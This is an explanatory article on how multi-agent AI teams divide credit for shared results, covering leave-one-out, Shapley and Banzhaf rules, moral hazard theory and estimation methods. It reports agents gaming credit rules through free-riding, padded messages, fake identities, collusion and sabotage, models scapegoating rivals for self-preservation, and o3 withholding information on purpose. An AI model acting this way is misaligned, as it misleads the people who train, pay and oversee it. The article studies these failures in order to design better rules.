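# Gameable credit assignment among cooperating AI agents

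## What it means to share credit among agents

Credit assignment is the problem of deciding how much of a team's result each member is responsible for. In artificial intelligence, it arises when several agents (programs that carry out a task by choosing one action after another) work on the same job. Most such agents now run on large language models, and a common arrangement has one agent plan the work, another do it and a third check it. Some teams are much larger, and the Chinese company Moonshot reports up to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 coordinated steps for its Kimi K2.6 model, according to Zhang's (2026) survey of how such teams learn, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*.

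Usually only the finished work gets a score. A formula called the credit rule then converts that score into a number for each agent, which is used either to train the agents or to pay whoever runs them. But an agent can often raise its number without improving the work. How easily it can do so depends a good deal on the rule, and also on who controls the agents.

### One score, several possible authors

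Suppose two agents each flip a fair coin. In one system, the team earns a point when the first agent's coin lands heads. In another, it earns a point when the second agent's does. The first agent determines the score in the first system and has no effect on it in the second. But the agents behave identically in both systems, and both teams score half the time, so the scores alone can't show which agent's coin counts. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) proves more generally that the distribution of a team's reward cannot by itself identify what an agent contributed, and that this ambiguity can arise in any system with two or more agents.

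The obvious fix is to record what each agent did next to each score. This works for the coins, but less well for agents that use tools and websites, because a text log can omit something that mattered. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a second survey by the same researcher, gives a small example in which even the question of whether an action helped or hurt can't be settled from the log. In a rough software-team version of the example, a tester sometimes rewrites a file and sometimes leaves it alone, depending on a condition that the log does not record, and every run succeeds. Perhaps rewriting always works, and the runs with a rewrite would have failed without one. Or perhaps leaving the file alone always works, and a rewrite would have ruined the other runs. Both explanations fit the log perfectly, but rewriting helps on average under the first and hurts under the second.

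Even with a full transcript, it is easy to blame the wrong agent or step. Who&When is a benchmark of 184 failed team runs in which human experts marked the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have rescued the run. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave these transcripts to twelve language models and asked where the runs had gone wrong. The best model, Claude Opus 5, named the right agent in 67% of the short runs (nine steps on average) and 82% of the long ones (29 steps). No model found the exact step more than 52% of the time in the short runs or 39% in the long ones. The models do better than chance, since random guessing names the right agent 29% and 12% of the time, according to *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and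 colleagues, 2026). Liao and colleagues explain that the task is hard because the visible symptom often appears after the mistake that caused it. For example, a tester may report a wrong output from code that correctly implements a plan, when the plan was based on a misreading of the request.

This is the easier half of the problem, since the benchmark guarantees that each failed run has one step to blame. A successful run has no such step. It can also contain useless messages, as *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) points out, so a rule that credits every step of a successful run lets agents earn credit without contributing.

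### A job worth 100 points

The standard way to define an agent's contribution precisely is counterfactual credit, which compares the actual run with one in which the agent's part is removed or replaced. Making these comparisons systematically requires a number for every possible group of agents S. This number is the coalition value, written v(S), and it represents what the agents in S would achieve without the others.

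Take a software job worth 100 points, with a planner, a coder and a tester.

| Agents on the job (S) | Result, v(S) |
|---|---:|
| Nobody | 0 |
| Planner alone | 0 |
| Tester alone | 0 |
| Planner and tester | 0 |
| Coder alone | 40 |
| Coder and tester | 60 |
| Planner and coder | 70 |
| All three | 100 |

An agent's marginal contribution is the change in a group's result when that agent joins. The planner's contribution depends on who is already in the group. It is 0 if the planner works alone, 30 if it joins the coder, and 40 if it joins the coder and the tester. Ben-Gal and Tong prove in general that the values of all groups can be found by adding up one fixed number per agent only if the agents never interact, meaning that each adds the same amount whoever else is present.

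So any single figure for the planner depends on which of its marginal contributions are counted. Leave-one-out credit counts only the contribution an agent makes when it joins last, which is the full team's result minus the result without that agent. This gives 40 to the planner, 100 to the coder and 30 to the tester. The Shapley value averages an agent's marginal contributions over every order in which the team could assemble.

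The values in the table also depend on what "without the planner" means. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026), which describes a system where language models of different sizes bid for tasks, takes the phrase literally and defines a group's value as the expected result when only that group takes part, in every role. Ben-Gal and Tong call this removal. Removal makes no sense for a pipeline that breaks when one stage disappears, and they define an alternative, retention, which keeps the agent in place and averages over what it might have produced. Retention therefore compares this plan with the planner's usual plan. An excellent planner that produced a plan of its usual quality would score about zero under retention and 40 under removal. Neither measure is wrong, but people who quote a "contribution" should know which one they have. Often they have neither, because developers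 rarely run the counterfactual and use a trained predictor or an overall score instead, according to Chen, Sun and colleagues in *The Trace Is the State* (2026).

### Credit for training and credit for payment

Leave-one-out credit in the example adds up to 40 + 100 + 30 = 170 points for a job worth 100. Whether that is a problem depends on how the credit is used.

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and then changes so that whatever preceded a high reward becomes more likely. The change is to its policy, the rule that maps what the agent has seen to what it does next (for a language model, the network's weights fix that rule). Credit used this way only sets the direction and size of an adjustment, so the agents' credits do not have to add up to the team's reward. A trainer could give the full 100 points to each of the three agents, 300 in all, and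 this "shared reward" is the simplest correct method. Ben-Gal and Tong show that the trainer can also subtract from the shared reward any quantity that does not depend on the agent's own output, and on average the training still pushes the agent towards a better team result.

When agents share a reward, the coder's and tester's luck adds noise to the planner's update. To reduce this noise, *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, an early paper in this research, argued for subtracting the part of the reward that other agents account for, so that what remains is mostly the agent's own effect.

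A training signal can also be flawed when the agents' shares add up to the right total. In an example from Ben-Gal and Tong, two agents answer the same question, and a router uses the first agent's answer 80% of the time. Winner-take-all gives the whole reward to the agent the router picks, so the shares always sum to the reward. If both answers are correct, the first agent earns 0.8 on average, even though removing it would not change the result. Training on that signal improves an agent's chances of being selected, partly at the expense of its competitors.

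Payment is different because somebody has to provide the extra 70 points, and it also involves people with costs of their own. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) studies teams in which only the total output is visible. Its central result is that no rule that divides exactly what the team earns among its members can make efficient effort an equilibrium, a situation in which no member gains by changing their own effort while the others keep theirs the same.

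*Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004), a set of notes that fills in the proof, gives an intuition that also applies to the example. Suppose the result falls five points short. The shortfall looks the same whoever caused it, so to discourage slacking, the rule must cut every member's reward by at least what that member would have saved by slacking. Near the efficient level of effort, that saving is about five points for each member. The three rewards must therefore fall by about fifteen points in total when the result is only five points short, which is impossible if the rule always distributes exactly what the team produced.

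A client can solve this problem by withholding money. If full effort costs each of the three agents' owners 20 points, the client can promise each owner 30 if the job reaches 100 and nothing otherwise. Slacking then saves an owner at most 20 points but loses 30. If the job succeeds, the client pays out 90 and keeps 10. Holmstrom gives this role to an outside principal, who runs a scheme in which payments don't always add up to the value produced. The drawback is that the client would gain more if the team just missed the target, keeping 99 points instead of 10.

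Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, explain why the training case is easier. A designer who builds the agents controls their whole "psychology", and so doesn't need auctions and the other devices economists use to get people to behave honestly. This holds only while one designer controls all the agents. A marketplace where strangers offer agents for hire is much closer to the setting Holmstrom studied.

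### Ways to game the measure

The same few tricks turn up in both settings. Here each one is applied to the planner, the coder and the tester.

- Free-riding, taking a share while contributing little: the tester approves the code without running it and collects a third of an equal split. (Researchers call an agent lazy if it learned this in training.)
- Inflating apparent work: the planner sends forty messages where two would do, because the rule counts messages.
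- Making oneself hard to replace: the planner keeps the requirements in a format only it can read, so that the other two would reach 40 without it instead of 60. Its leave-one-out credit rises from 40 to 60 while the team still scores 100.
- False-name manipulation, also known as a Sybil attack: the tester registers as two testers, and its part of an equal split goes from a third to a half.
- Collusion, coordination that raises the agents' own rewards at the expense of what the scheme was meant to reward: the coder and the tester give each other top marks whatever the work is like.
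- Sabotage: the coder passes the tester an outdated file, so that the tester's checks fail and its score drops.

Which way of gaming credit succeeds depends on what the rule measures. Zhang's survey of team training links free-riding to a shared team reward, and redundant tool calls to a reward for each call. Padded messages appear when a judge, a model that scores the work in place of an objective test, rates each message separately. If the judge and the agents come from the same model family, they can drift together until the scores carry no information. Moonshot ran into the inflation problem with Kimi K2.5. A bonus for working in parallel encourages the lead agent to start helpers that do nothing useful, so the company added a reward for helpers that finish, and gradually reduced both bonuses to zero during training.

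For agent markets, *Developer Investment in Agentic Platforms* (2026) argues that a platform should not price agents by calls, users or revenue alone, because transaction counts can overstate the contribution of a busy agent that duplicates what others already do. *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025) gives an example of sabotage. It had competing language models review one another's proposals, and some reviews contained scapegoating, meaning negative verdicts on rivals given for self-preservation. A fair judge made competitive behaviour less frequent.

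### Accident and strategy

An agent can do any of this without anything resembling a plan. Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s3*, trained teams of four small language models on a task where each agent holds one private number and somebody must submit the complete sorted list. With one reward shared by the whole team, 93% of attempts succeeded. With a reward only for the agent's own correct list, 13% did. Sending a number never raised the sender's own reward, so training gave no support to sending, and more and more agents waited to read the others' numbers first until many never sent theirs at all. The cure was to change the reward. (The experiment used one training run per condition, and in a second task, where any agent could find the exit from a maze alone, individual rewards did about as well as shared ones.)

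*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) reports behaviour that looks more deliberate. Ten copies of a model had to complete tasks using information held by the other copies. Sending information carried no penalty, and every copy was told to maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the possible total. When the experimenters' software answered all requests automatically, o3 reached 95%, so it could clearly request what it needed and submit the work. The models' 8,807 private reasoning notes suggested that they explicitly chose to withhold information.

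Yadav and colleagues concede that such notes may rationalise a choice rather than cause it. Their "uncooperative" label also fits some models better than others, since they apply it to o3-mini, which answered 95% of the requests it received in the ordinary version of the game. Withholding earned these models nothing, so it was hardly gaming in the sense of the list above. It may be a habit left over from earlier training, in which case accident and strategy are hard to tell apart.

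The distinction still matters for choosing a remedy. Yadav and colleagues found that a small bonus for sharing helped the models that withheld, while explicit step-by-step instructions helped the ones that did the task poorly. Where training has reinforced the wrong behavior, retraining with a better reward may well be enough, as it was for the silent teams. But an agent or owner that plans around the credit rule will also plan around an improved one. The rule then has to work even when everyone knows it and acts on it to their own best advantage, and it probably also needs identity checks and some penalty for cheating.

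## Choosing a rule to divide the reward

The simplest credit rule splits the team's reward equally. The planner, the coder and the tester each receive 33.3 of the 100 points. This rule doesn't measure contributions, so agents can't inflate them, but an agent that does nothing also receives 33.3 points. The main alternatives reward marginal contributions.

### Leave-one-out credit and difference rewards

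Leave-one-out credit counts only what an agent adds when it joins last. It goes back to work by Wolpert and Tumer at NASA in the late 1990s on large systems of learning agents, such as routers in a computer network.

*Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, posted online in 2011, illustrates the problem it addresses with an example. Six drivers travel between two towns by two routes, and each driver's cost depends on how crowded the roads are. At first, each driver's cost is 83. Then a short cut opens between the routes, every driver takes the route with the lowest cost to itself, and each driver's cost rises to 92. The drivers' costs add up exactly to the total, but the total rises when each driver minimises its own cost, because no driver counts the delay it causes the others.

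The paper's remedy is to reward each agent with a difference:

reward = G(what happened) − G(what happened, with the agent's effects set to zero)

Here G is the score of the whole system. The paper calls this the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film, and most later researchers call it a difference reward. The proof that it aligns the agent with the system is short. Nothing the agent does can change the second term, because that term leaves out all of its effects. So if the agent raises its own reward, it raises G by the same amount. According to *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, every difference reward has this property, including one that compares the agent's action with its average action. (That version is close to what Ben-Gal and Tong call retention.)

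The proof depends on the agent being unable to influence the comparison, a condition that is easy to break. The planner broke it by using a private format, which reduced what the coder and the tester could do without the planner. The formula above would prevent this by also removing the format's effects. In practice, however, designers can sometimes trace only an agent's most prominent effects, according to the paper.

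*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) uses leave-one-out credit to train teams of language models, but it uses a different rule to reward the agent that writes the final answer, because without that agent there is no answer to score.

### The Shapley and Banzhaf values

The Shapley value averages an agent's marginal contribution over every order in which the agents could join, rather than assuming that the agent always joins last. Three agents can join in six orders, and an agent's marginal contribution can depend on which agents joined before it.

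| Order of arrival | Planner adds | Coder adds | Tester adds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Planner, coder, tester | 0 | 70 | 30 |
| Planner, tester, coder | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Coder, planner, tester | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| Coder, tester, planner | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Tester, planner, coder | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Tester, coder, planner | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 18.3 | 68.3 | 13.3 |

With n agents, the Shapley value of agent i is

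φ(i) = sum over all groups S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where |S| is the number of agents in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the agents in S arrive before i. The number of groups doubles with every extra agent, so developers of larger teams usually have to estimate the result.

The economist Lloyd Shapley showed in 1953 that only one rule has four properties. *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (Eslami, 2026) lists them as efficiency, symmetry, the null-player property and additivity. Efficiency means that the shares add up to the team's result. Symmetry means that two agents that add the same to every group receive the same share, and the null-player property means that an agent that never adds anything receives nothing. Additivity means that if a client scores two jobs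 separately, an agent's credit for both together is the sum of its credits for each. Equal shares violate the null-player property, and leave-one-out credit violates efficiency. None of the four properties concerns how hard an agent chooses to work.

The Banzhaf value, named after a lawyer who used a version of it in the 1960s to measure voting power, averages an agent's marginal contributions over groups rather than orders. The tester adds 0 when it joins nobody, 0 when it joins the planner, 20 when it joins the coder and 30 when it joins both, so its Banzhaf value is 12.5. The same calculation gives 17.5 for the planner and 67.5 for the coder. The total is 97.5, so a client who wants to pay out exactly 100 has to rescale the shares. The Shapley and Banzhaf values are close here because they average the same marginal contributions with slightly different weights. The Shapley value gives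 a weight of one third each to joining nobody and joining both other agents, and one sixth to joining either one alone, while the Banzhaf value gives all four cases a quarter.

### Will the tester run the tests?

Suppose the tester's owner can choose whether to run the tests, which would use resources of the owner's worth 15 points. Testing raises the job's score from 70 to 100, so it is worthwhile for the team and client taken together. The rule for dividing the reward determines whether it is also worthwhile for the owner.

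Under equal shares, the owner receives a third of 100 if the tester works and a third of 70 if it doesn't, so testing earns an extra 10. Under the Shapley value, an idle tester adds nothing to any group and earns 0, so testing earns 13.3. Both amounts are less than the 15 that testing costs, so the owner skips it. Leave-one-out credit pays the owner the full 30 that testing adds to the reward.

| Rule | Planner | Coder | Tester | Total | Tester's gain from testing |
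|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Equal shares | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 100 | 10 |
| Leave-one-out | 40 | 100 | 30 | 170 | 30 |
| Shapley | 18.3 | 68.3 | 13.3 | 100 | 13.3 |
| Banzhaf | 17.5 | 67.5 | 12.5 | 97.5 | 12.5 |

In training, the problem appears only if the tester's reward includes a penalty, such as one for the text it generates. Without a penalty, dividing the reward by three makes the updates smaller but doesn't change their direction. Leave-one-out credit also keeps the right direction. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that the Shapley value does so if every comparison it averages does. This condition holds for retention but not in general for removal. In their pre-registered training experiment with nine agents, the agents learned faster from a removal-based signal than from shared reward and tolerated twice the learning rate. With three agents, they found no clear difference.

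Paying the agents their leave-one-out credit requires 70 points from outside the job. The client could try to recover them by charging entry fees in advance, say 20 for the planner, 40 for the coder and 10 for the tester. The fees don't depend on what anyone does later, so they don't change the incentives. If everyone works, the net payments are 20, 60 and 20, which add up to 100.

But the budget balances only when every agent works. If the tester slacks, the result falls to 70, and the leave-one-out credits become 30, 70 and 0. After fees, the agents receive 10, 30 and −10, a total of 30. The result has fallen by 30 points while total pay has fallen by 70, and the client keeps the remaining 40.

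### Holmstrom's theorem and its assumptions

Holmstrom's theorem shows that this imbalance extends beyond leave-one-out credit. The quickest derivation, which Border gives before the full proof, needs only a little calculus. It assumes that each agent chooses its effort on a continuous scale and that its reward depends only on the team's total output.

At the efficient level of effort, a little more work by any agent adds as much output as it costs. (If it added more, the agent should work harder.) But each agent compares that cost with its own extra reward, so it will stop at the efficient level only if its reward rises by one point for every extra point of output. With three agents, the total reward must therefore rise by three points for every extra point of output, but it rises by only one if the agents always share exactly what they produce.

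Border calls this a "fake proof" because it covers only rules in which pay changes smoothly. A client could use a rule in which pay jumps suddenly, such as a bonus for reaching a target. The full proof covers these rules too, by comparing small shortfalls of the same size, each caused by a different agent.

That comparison requires a shortfall that any agent could have caused, and the example of the planner, coder and tester doesn't have one. If only one of them can slack, and slacking means doing nothing, a result of 70 means the tester slacked and a result of 60 means the planner did. A client could pay the planner, coder and tester 30, 50 and 20 for a result of 100, and 25, 45 and 0 for a result of 70. The tester would then save 15 by slacking but lose 20 in pay, and the client would always pay out exactly what the job earned. The theorem applies again once agents can do their work slightly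 worse, because any of them could have caused a result of 97.

More detailed measurement can help even then. *Joint Production in Teams* studies output that has several separately measured dimensions, such as speed and number of bugs. Efficient pay with a balanced budget is generally possible if the number of output dimensions is greater than the total number of effort dimensions across all agents divided by one less than the number of agents. For three agents who each choose a single level of effort, this threshold is 3/2, so one measure of output is too few, but two are generally enough.

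The theorem also assumes that agents care only about their average pay minus the cost of their effort. This may be reasonable for a company that runs thousands of jobs. For risk-averse members, *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) describes a "massacre" contract that punishes all but one of them when the result is poor. The budget balances because the lucky member presumably receives what the others lose, and fear of a large loss can be enough to keep everyone working.

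Another option is to fund the reward from outside the team. Holmstrom concluded that firms with partly separate owners have an advantage over partnerships that distribute all their output among members. *Slack and Budget Breaking in Threshold Team Production* (2026) considers an outsider who benefits when the job is finished and posts a fixed bounty for finishing it. The remaining risk is that, if delay has a value of its own, a group of agents may hold back together and share the proceeds, even where no agent would gain by holding back alone.

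When there are several teams, the outside money for one team can come from another. In *A New Solution for the Moral Hazard Problem in Team Production* (2014), the team that contributes least pays the team that contributes most, in proportion to the difference between their contributions. The budget balances across the teams but not within each one. In an experiment, contributions came close to the optimum when the experimenters chose suitable parameters.

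The theorem rules out perfectly efficient effort but gives little information about how large the loss will be. If testing took 9 points of effort instead of 15, equal shares would be enough.

### Do language models follow the incentive?

A language model needn't behave like the self-interested worker in the theory. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tested this with a game in which an agent can either answer an easy question for 0.35 points or give up that reward and pay a fee to uncover a hazard facing another agent. With the other agent's behaviour scripted, uncovering the hazard guarantees the team's success, which is worth one point in total. The agent receives a stated share of that point, so it gains from helping only if its share is larger than 0.35 plus the fee. With an equal split between two agents, for example, the fee must be below 0.15.

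Three of the five models tested this way switched from not helping to helping close to the predicted point. GPT-5.6 Sol never helped when helping would lower its reward by 0.05 points, and always helped when it would raise its reward by 0.05. Nemotron-3 Ultra helped in 0 of 405 decisions at that loss and 404 of 405 at that gain. Claude Opus 4.8 also switched near the predicted point, but it still helped in 46% of all cases where helping lowered its own reward. Fable 5 helped in 98% of those cases, despite answering every question about the payoffs correctly. Malenfant reports that explanations from Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 sometimes acknowledged the loss and put the other agent's safety first.

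A client probably shouldn't rely on this generosity. In a version of the game without scripted partners, Fable 5 uncovered hazards in 56% of cases when doing so was free, and in 6% when the fee was 0.15.

### Do Shapley shares rule out free-riding?

Papers on language-model teams often recommend the Shapley value as protection against free-riding. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, which proposes a training method without testing it, states that Shapley shares divide the reward "with no credit inflation or free-riding". It adds that duplicated work earns almost nothing and that sabotage can't increase an agent's share.

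The claim is right about an agent that contributes nothing, since the Shapley value's null-player property gives that agent no reward. But an agent may still prefer to do nothing, as the tester did, because the Shapley value doesn't guarantee that the reward for working will outweigh the effort.

Duplicated work is a clearer counterexample. Suppose two agents can each do the whole 100-point job alone, and together they still produce 100. Whichever agent joins first adds 100 and the other adds nothing, so averaging over the two orders gives each a Shapley value of 50. Their Banzhaf values are also 50. An owner who spends 20 points to run the second agent makes a profit of 30, although the client gains nothing from it. The second agent may be a copy of the first under a false name.

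Leave-one-out credit goes wrong in the opposite way. Removing either agent alone changes nothing, so both receive zero. That is correct for each agent taken separately, but the client still needs one of them, and if zero pay makes both leave, nobody does the job.

More generally, when agents make one another more useful, as in the software team, an agent adds most when it joins last, so its Shapley value is lower than its leave-one-out credit. When agents' work overlaps, the Shapley value is the higher of the two, as Eslami proves. Shapley shares can therefore discourage worthwhile work in the first kind of team and attract unneeded agents to the second.

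The same gap can affect which agents are included. Eslami proposes contacting each agent with a probability that depends on its predicted Shapley value minus its running cost. For the tester, this difference is 13.3 − 15 = −1.7, so the probability is below one half. Yet adding the tester to the other two agents raises the net result by 15.

Sabotage can also raise an agent's share. The planner's private format leaves the team's score at 100 but raises the planner's Shapley value from 18.3 to 25, while the coder's falls from 68.3 to 65 and the tester's from 13.3 to 10. The claim assumes that sabotage shrinks the amount to be divided, but the planner's format lowers only the scores of groups that never form.

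The Shapley value also doesn't correct a badly chosen score. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai et al., 2026) defines Shapley credit for a team that submits a combined list of findings. If the score is the fraction of true findings that the list contains, any extra claim with some chance of being true raises the expected score, so the team is rewarded for guessing. Subtracting points for false claims discourages this. If a false claim loses as many points as a true one gains, adding a claim raises the expected score only if the claim is more than 50% likely to be true. If a false claim loses three times as many, the threshold is 75%.

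Shapley shares can look safer than they are when they are in the core, meaning that no group of agents could earn more by leaving and working on its own. The software team's Shapley shares easily meet this condition. For instance, the planner and the coder receive 86.7 between them, but could earn only 70 without the tester. Even so, the tester still does better by staying in the team and doing nothing.

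In *A Historical Interaction-Enhanced Shapley Policy Gradient Algorithm for Multi-Agent Credit Assignment*, Ding, Sun and colleagues (2026) divide half the reward equally and half by Shapley value. They include the equal half because an agent whose contribution is hard to estimate might otherwise go unrewarded for a long time and learn badly. In their tests on simulated robots and similar tasks, the mixture beat existing methods. As a rule for dividing the reward, it would make the tester's problem slightly worse than pure Shapley shares do, since testing would earn 11.7. Ding and colleagues also state that the mixture is in the core whenever agents never make one another less useful. This claim is too strong. If one of three agents produces all 100 points alone, the mixture gives it 66.7, so it would do better by leaving.

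### Letting agents negotiate their shares

In all these calculations, somebody knows the coalition values. In *Shapley-Coop*, Hua, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried having self-interested language-model agents work out the shares themselves. Before acting, each agent considers whether its plan will help or harm the others, and asks for or offers a payment accordingly. After the job, it adds up the team's reward from the record of the run, estimates what the team would have earned without it, uses this to calculate a Shapley value, and negotiates. The agents state their intentions, propose transfers with reasons, and accept, reject or counter one another's proposals.

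The printed formula for the Shapley step contains an error. It averages the agent's marginal contribution to the full team over every group, but that contribution is the same for every group, so the result is leave-one-out credit. Claims computed this way can add up to far more than the reward available to share.

In the smallest test, an escape room, one agent must give up 1 point to pull a lever so that the other can earn 10 by going through a door. The Shapley value of each is 4.5, so the agent at the door should hand over 5.5. DeepSeek-V3 agents consistently failed without negotiation and cooperated only occasionally with ordinary negotiation. When they reasoned about help and harm before acting, they cooperated, but the agent that first reached an agreement could take an unfair share. With the full procedure, the payoffs came close to the Shapley split.

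In the second test, four heroes fought a monster. An attack earned a hero 2 points, while healing a teammate or drawing the monster's attacks earned 0.5, so each hero had a reason to leave the supporting work to others. With the full procedure, they shared this work more evenly. At the three levels of difficulty, the largest gap between a hero's share of the reward and its expected share was 0.9, 2.9 and 1.6 percentage points. The expected shares were all between 22% and 30%, so giving every hero 25% would already have come close, with largest gaps of 4.5, 3.3 and 2.9 percentage points. Compared with that equal split, the negotiation narrowed the gap a lot at the first level but very little at the second.

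The third test is closer to real work. Agents in a simulated software company built two small programs, and Hua and colleagues compared each role's reward with a benchmark based on code, decisions, documents and bug fixes. On a body-mass calculator, the chief technology officer and the programmer each received 25% of the reward, but the benchmark was 5.0% to 11.7% for the technology officer and 30.9% to 47.1% for the programmer. Rewards on the second program, a painting app, were closer to the benchmark. The programmer's 35% was within the benchmark range, although the product officer again received more than the benchmark.

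In the negotiations over the painting app, each agent's share depended heavily on argument. The chief executive first asked for 20%, saying its approval had been "critical", and ended with 5%. The product officer asked for 25%, the technology officer for 15%, and the programmer for up to 40%, arguing that there would be no app without its work. These four requests add up to 100% at most, which would have left nothing for the code reviewer and the counsellor. Those two received 30% between them.

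An agent could misstate its contribution under this procedure. It estimates for itself what the team would have achieved without it, and only the other agents' objections could prevent it from exaggerating its contribution. Hua and colleagues never included an agent that deliberately exaggerated, so their results don't show whether those objections would be enough.

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism from economics makes honesty each participant's best strategy under ideal conditions. It charges or pays each participant according to its effect on everyone else and, like leave-one-out credit, generally doesn't balance the budget. Eslami considers it an open question whether payments based on estimated Shapley values could offer any similar guarantee.

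## Estimating what each agent contributed

The rules for dividing a reward all need coalition values, but a developer with a real team usually has only a record of some runs and a score for each. The developer has to estimate what the team would have scored without the planner, or with a different plan. To do this, the developer can train a model to predict the missing scores, or make that change and run the team again.

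Research on robots and simulated games mostly relied on prediction because returning to an earlier moment means resetting the world, which is difficult or impossible. Chen and colleagues point out that researchers also relied on prediction for language-model teams, although many of those teams work entirely through text, which is much easier to restore to an earlier state.

### Predicting the missing scores

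One early approach, value decomposition, learns a number for each agent from the team's score alone. In value-decomposition networks (VDN), which Sunehag and colleagues introduced in 2017, each agent has a network that gives a number, Q, to every action the agent could take. Training adjusts the networks until the numbers for the chosen actions add up to a good prediction of the team's reward:

Q(team) = Q(planner's action) + Q(coder's action) + Q(tester's action)

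After training, each agent can take the action with its own highest number without knowing what the others will do.

A sum of separate scores for each agent cannot describe a job in which the agents' actions need to match. Suppose the planner and the coder each pick a file format, A or B, without seeing the other's choice. The job scores 100 if both pick A, 80 if both pick B, and 0 if they differ. If each job score were the sum of one number for the planner's choice and one for the coder's, the two matching cases would have the same total as the two mismatched cases, but the totals are 180 and 0.

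QMIX, by Rashid and colleagues, replaces the sum with a more flexible learned function, restricted so that raising an agent's number can never lower the team's. It still can't represent the file format example, because A is the planner's better choice only if the coder picks A too. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* raises the same objection for language models, since a message that helps in one context can do harm in another.

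Even where the sum fits well, a client can't use the agents' separate numbers to tell which agent contributed more, because adding 10 to all the planner's numbers and subtracting 10 from all the coder's leaves every prediction unchanged. Each agent can still use its own numbers to find its best action.

COMA (short for counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients), which Foerster and colleagues published in 2018, comes closer to measuring a contribution. It trains one model, called a critic, to predict the team's reward from the situation s and the actions u of all the agents. The credit for agent a is

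A(a) = Q(s, u) − sum over actions u′ of [ π(u′ | what a has seen) × Q(s, u with a's action replaced by u′) ]

where π is the probability that the agent would have chosen u′. The sum is the counterfactual baseline, the predicted reward averaged over everything the agent might have done while the others' actions stay the same.

Suppose the planner can write three plans, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the critic predicts rewards of 100, 70 and 40. The baseline is 50 + 21 + 8 = 79, so the three plans receive credits of +21, −9 and −39. Training then makes the first plan more likely and the others less likely.

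COMA needs a short list of possible actions, but a language model's action is a whole message, so the baseline can't cover every alternative. The baseline also relies on the critic's predictions. Chen and colleagues tested how well a critic can rank alternative messages in a two-agent maths team. They compared its rankings with the scores the team got by continuing from each message 16 times, and the correlation was 0.29. Using four continuations per message instead of the critic gave a correlation of 0.69, close to the 0.73 between two separate sets of 16 continuations. Training the critic on four times as much data didn't close the gap.

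### Running the team without one agent

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) trains a team in which a planner splits a question into subtasks and workers answer them using tools such as web search. Its method, SHARP, takes a finished run, masks what one worker contributed, and has the planner answer without it. The worker's credit is the score of the real run minus the score of the masked one. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, so the credit is 1, 0 or −1. Although the S in SHARP stands for Shapley, the formula computes leave-one-out credit.

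One question was what percentage of the world's Jews in 1931 belonged to the group that most Jews belong to today. A worker looked up the figure for Ashkenazi Jews, 92%, and the planner answered correctly. The planner guessed 85% when the worker's reply was masked, so the worker's credit was 1.

Another question was which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. The worker replied that formal parties did not exist yet, and the planner repeated this and scored 0. Without the worker, the planner answered "Democratic-Republican" and scored 1, so the comparison counted the worker as harmful. But the worker was right, because American parties emerged in the 1790s. Even a perfectly executed comparison carries any scoring mistake into its estimate of what the worker contributed.

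SHARP adds this credit to a shared reward of equal weight and a small bonus for valid tool calls. Its average score across four question-answering benchmarks was 32.6, compared with 30.8 for the best competing method, which used a shared reward. The largest gain was on MuSiQue, from 47.0 to 50.8, or about eight questions in a 200-question test. The masked runs nearly doubled the training time per batch, from 684 to 1,345 seconds, but the trained team used about 9% fewer tokens per question.

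Most of these comparisons show no difference. Even after training, masking a worker turned success into failure in 13.0% of worker calls and failure into success in 4.4%. The remaining calls received zero credit.

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization* (CCPO) uses a simpler team. A thinker writes out some reasoning, and a solver reads it and gives the final answer. The solver also answers the question without seeing the reasoning, and the thinker's credit is

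score of the team's answer − score of the solver's answer alone

The solver's reward combines these two scores, with more weight on the team's score when the thinker has been helpful in the past.

The table shows accuracy in percent after training with a shared reward and, after the arrow, with CCPO.

| Model | MATH500 | AIME25 | AMC23 | Gaokao 2023 | MinervaMath |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.0 → 61.0 | – | 20.0 → 35.0 | 43.9 → 41.6 | 13.6 → 14.7 |
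| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.8 → 53.4 | – | 25.0 → 35.0 | 38.7 → 39.5 | 16.5 → 20.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.4 → 77.6 | 13.3 → 10.0 | 57.5 → 45.0 | 57.7 → 59.7 | 24.6 → 26.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 78.0 → 79.4 | 13.3 → 6.7 | 42.5 → 52.5 | 58.7 → 57.4 | 26.8 → 27.9 |

CCPO does better in 13 of the 18 comparisons and worse in the other five. On MATH500, the benchmark closest to the training problems, it scores higher with all four models, but only by 5 to 11 questions out of 500. AMC23 has only 40 questions, so the 15-point gain there is six questions and the 12.5-point loss is five. Each figure comes from a single training run, and CCPO also used more computation than training with the shared reward.

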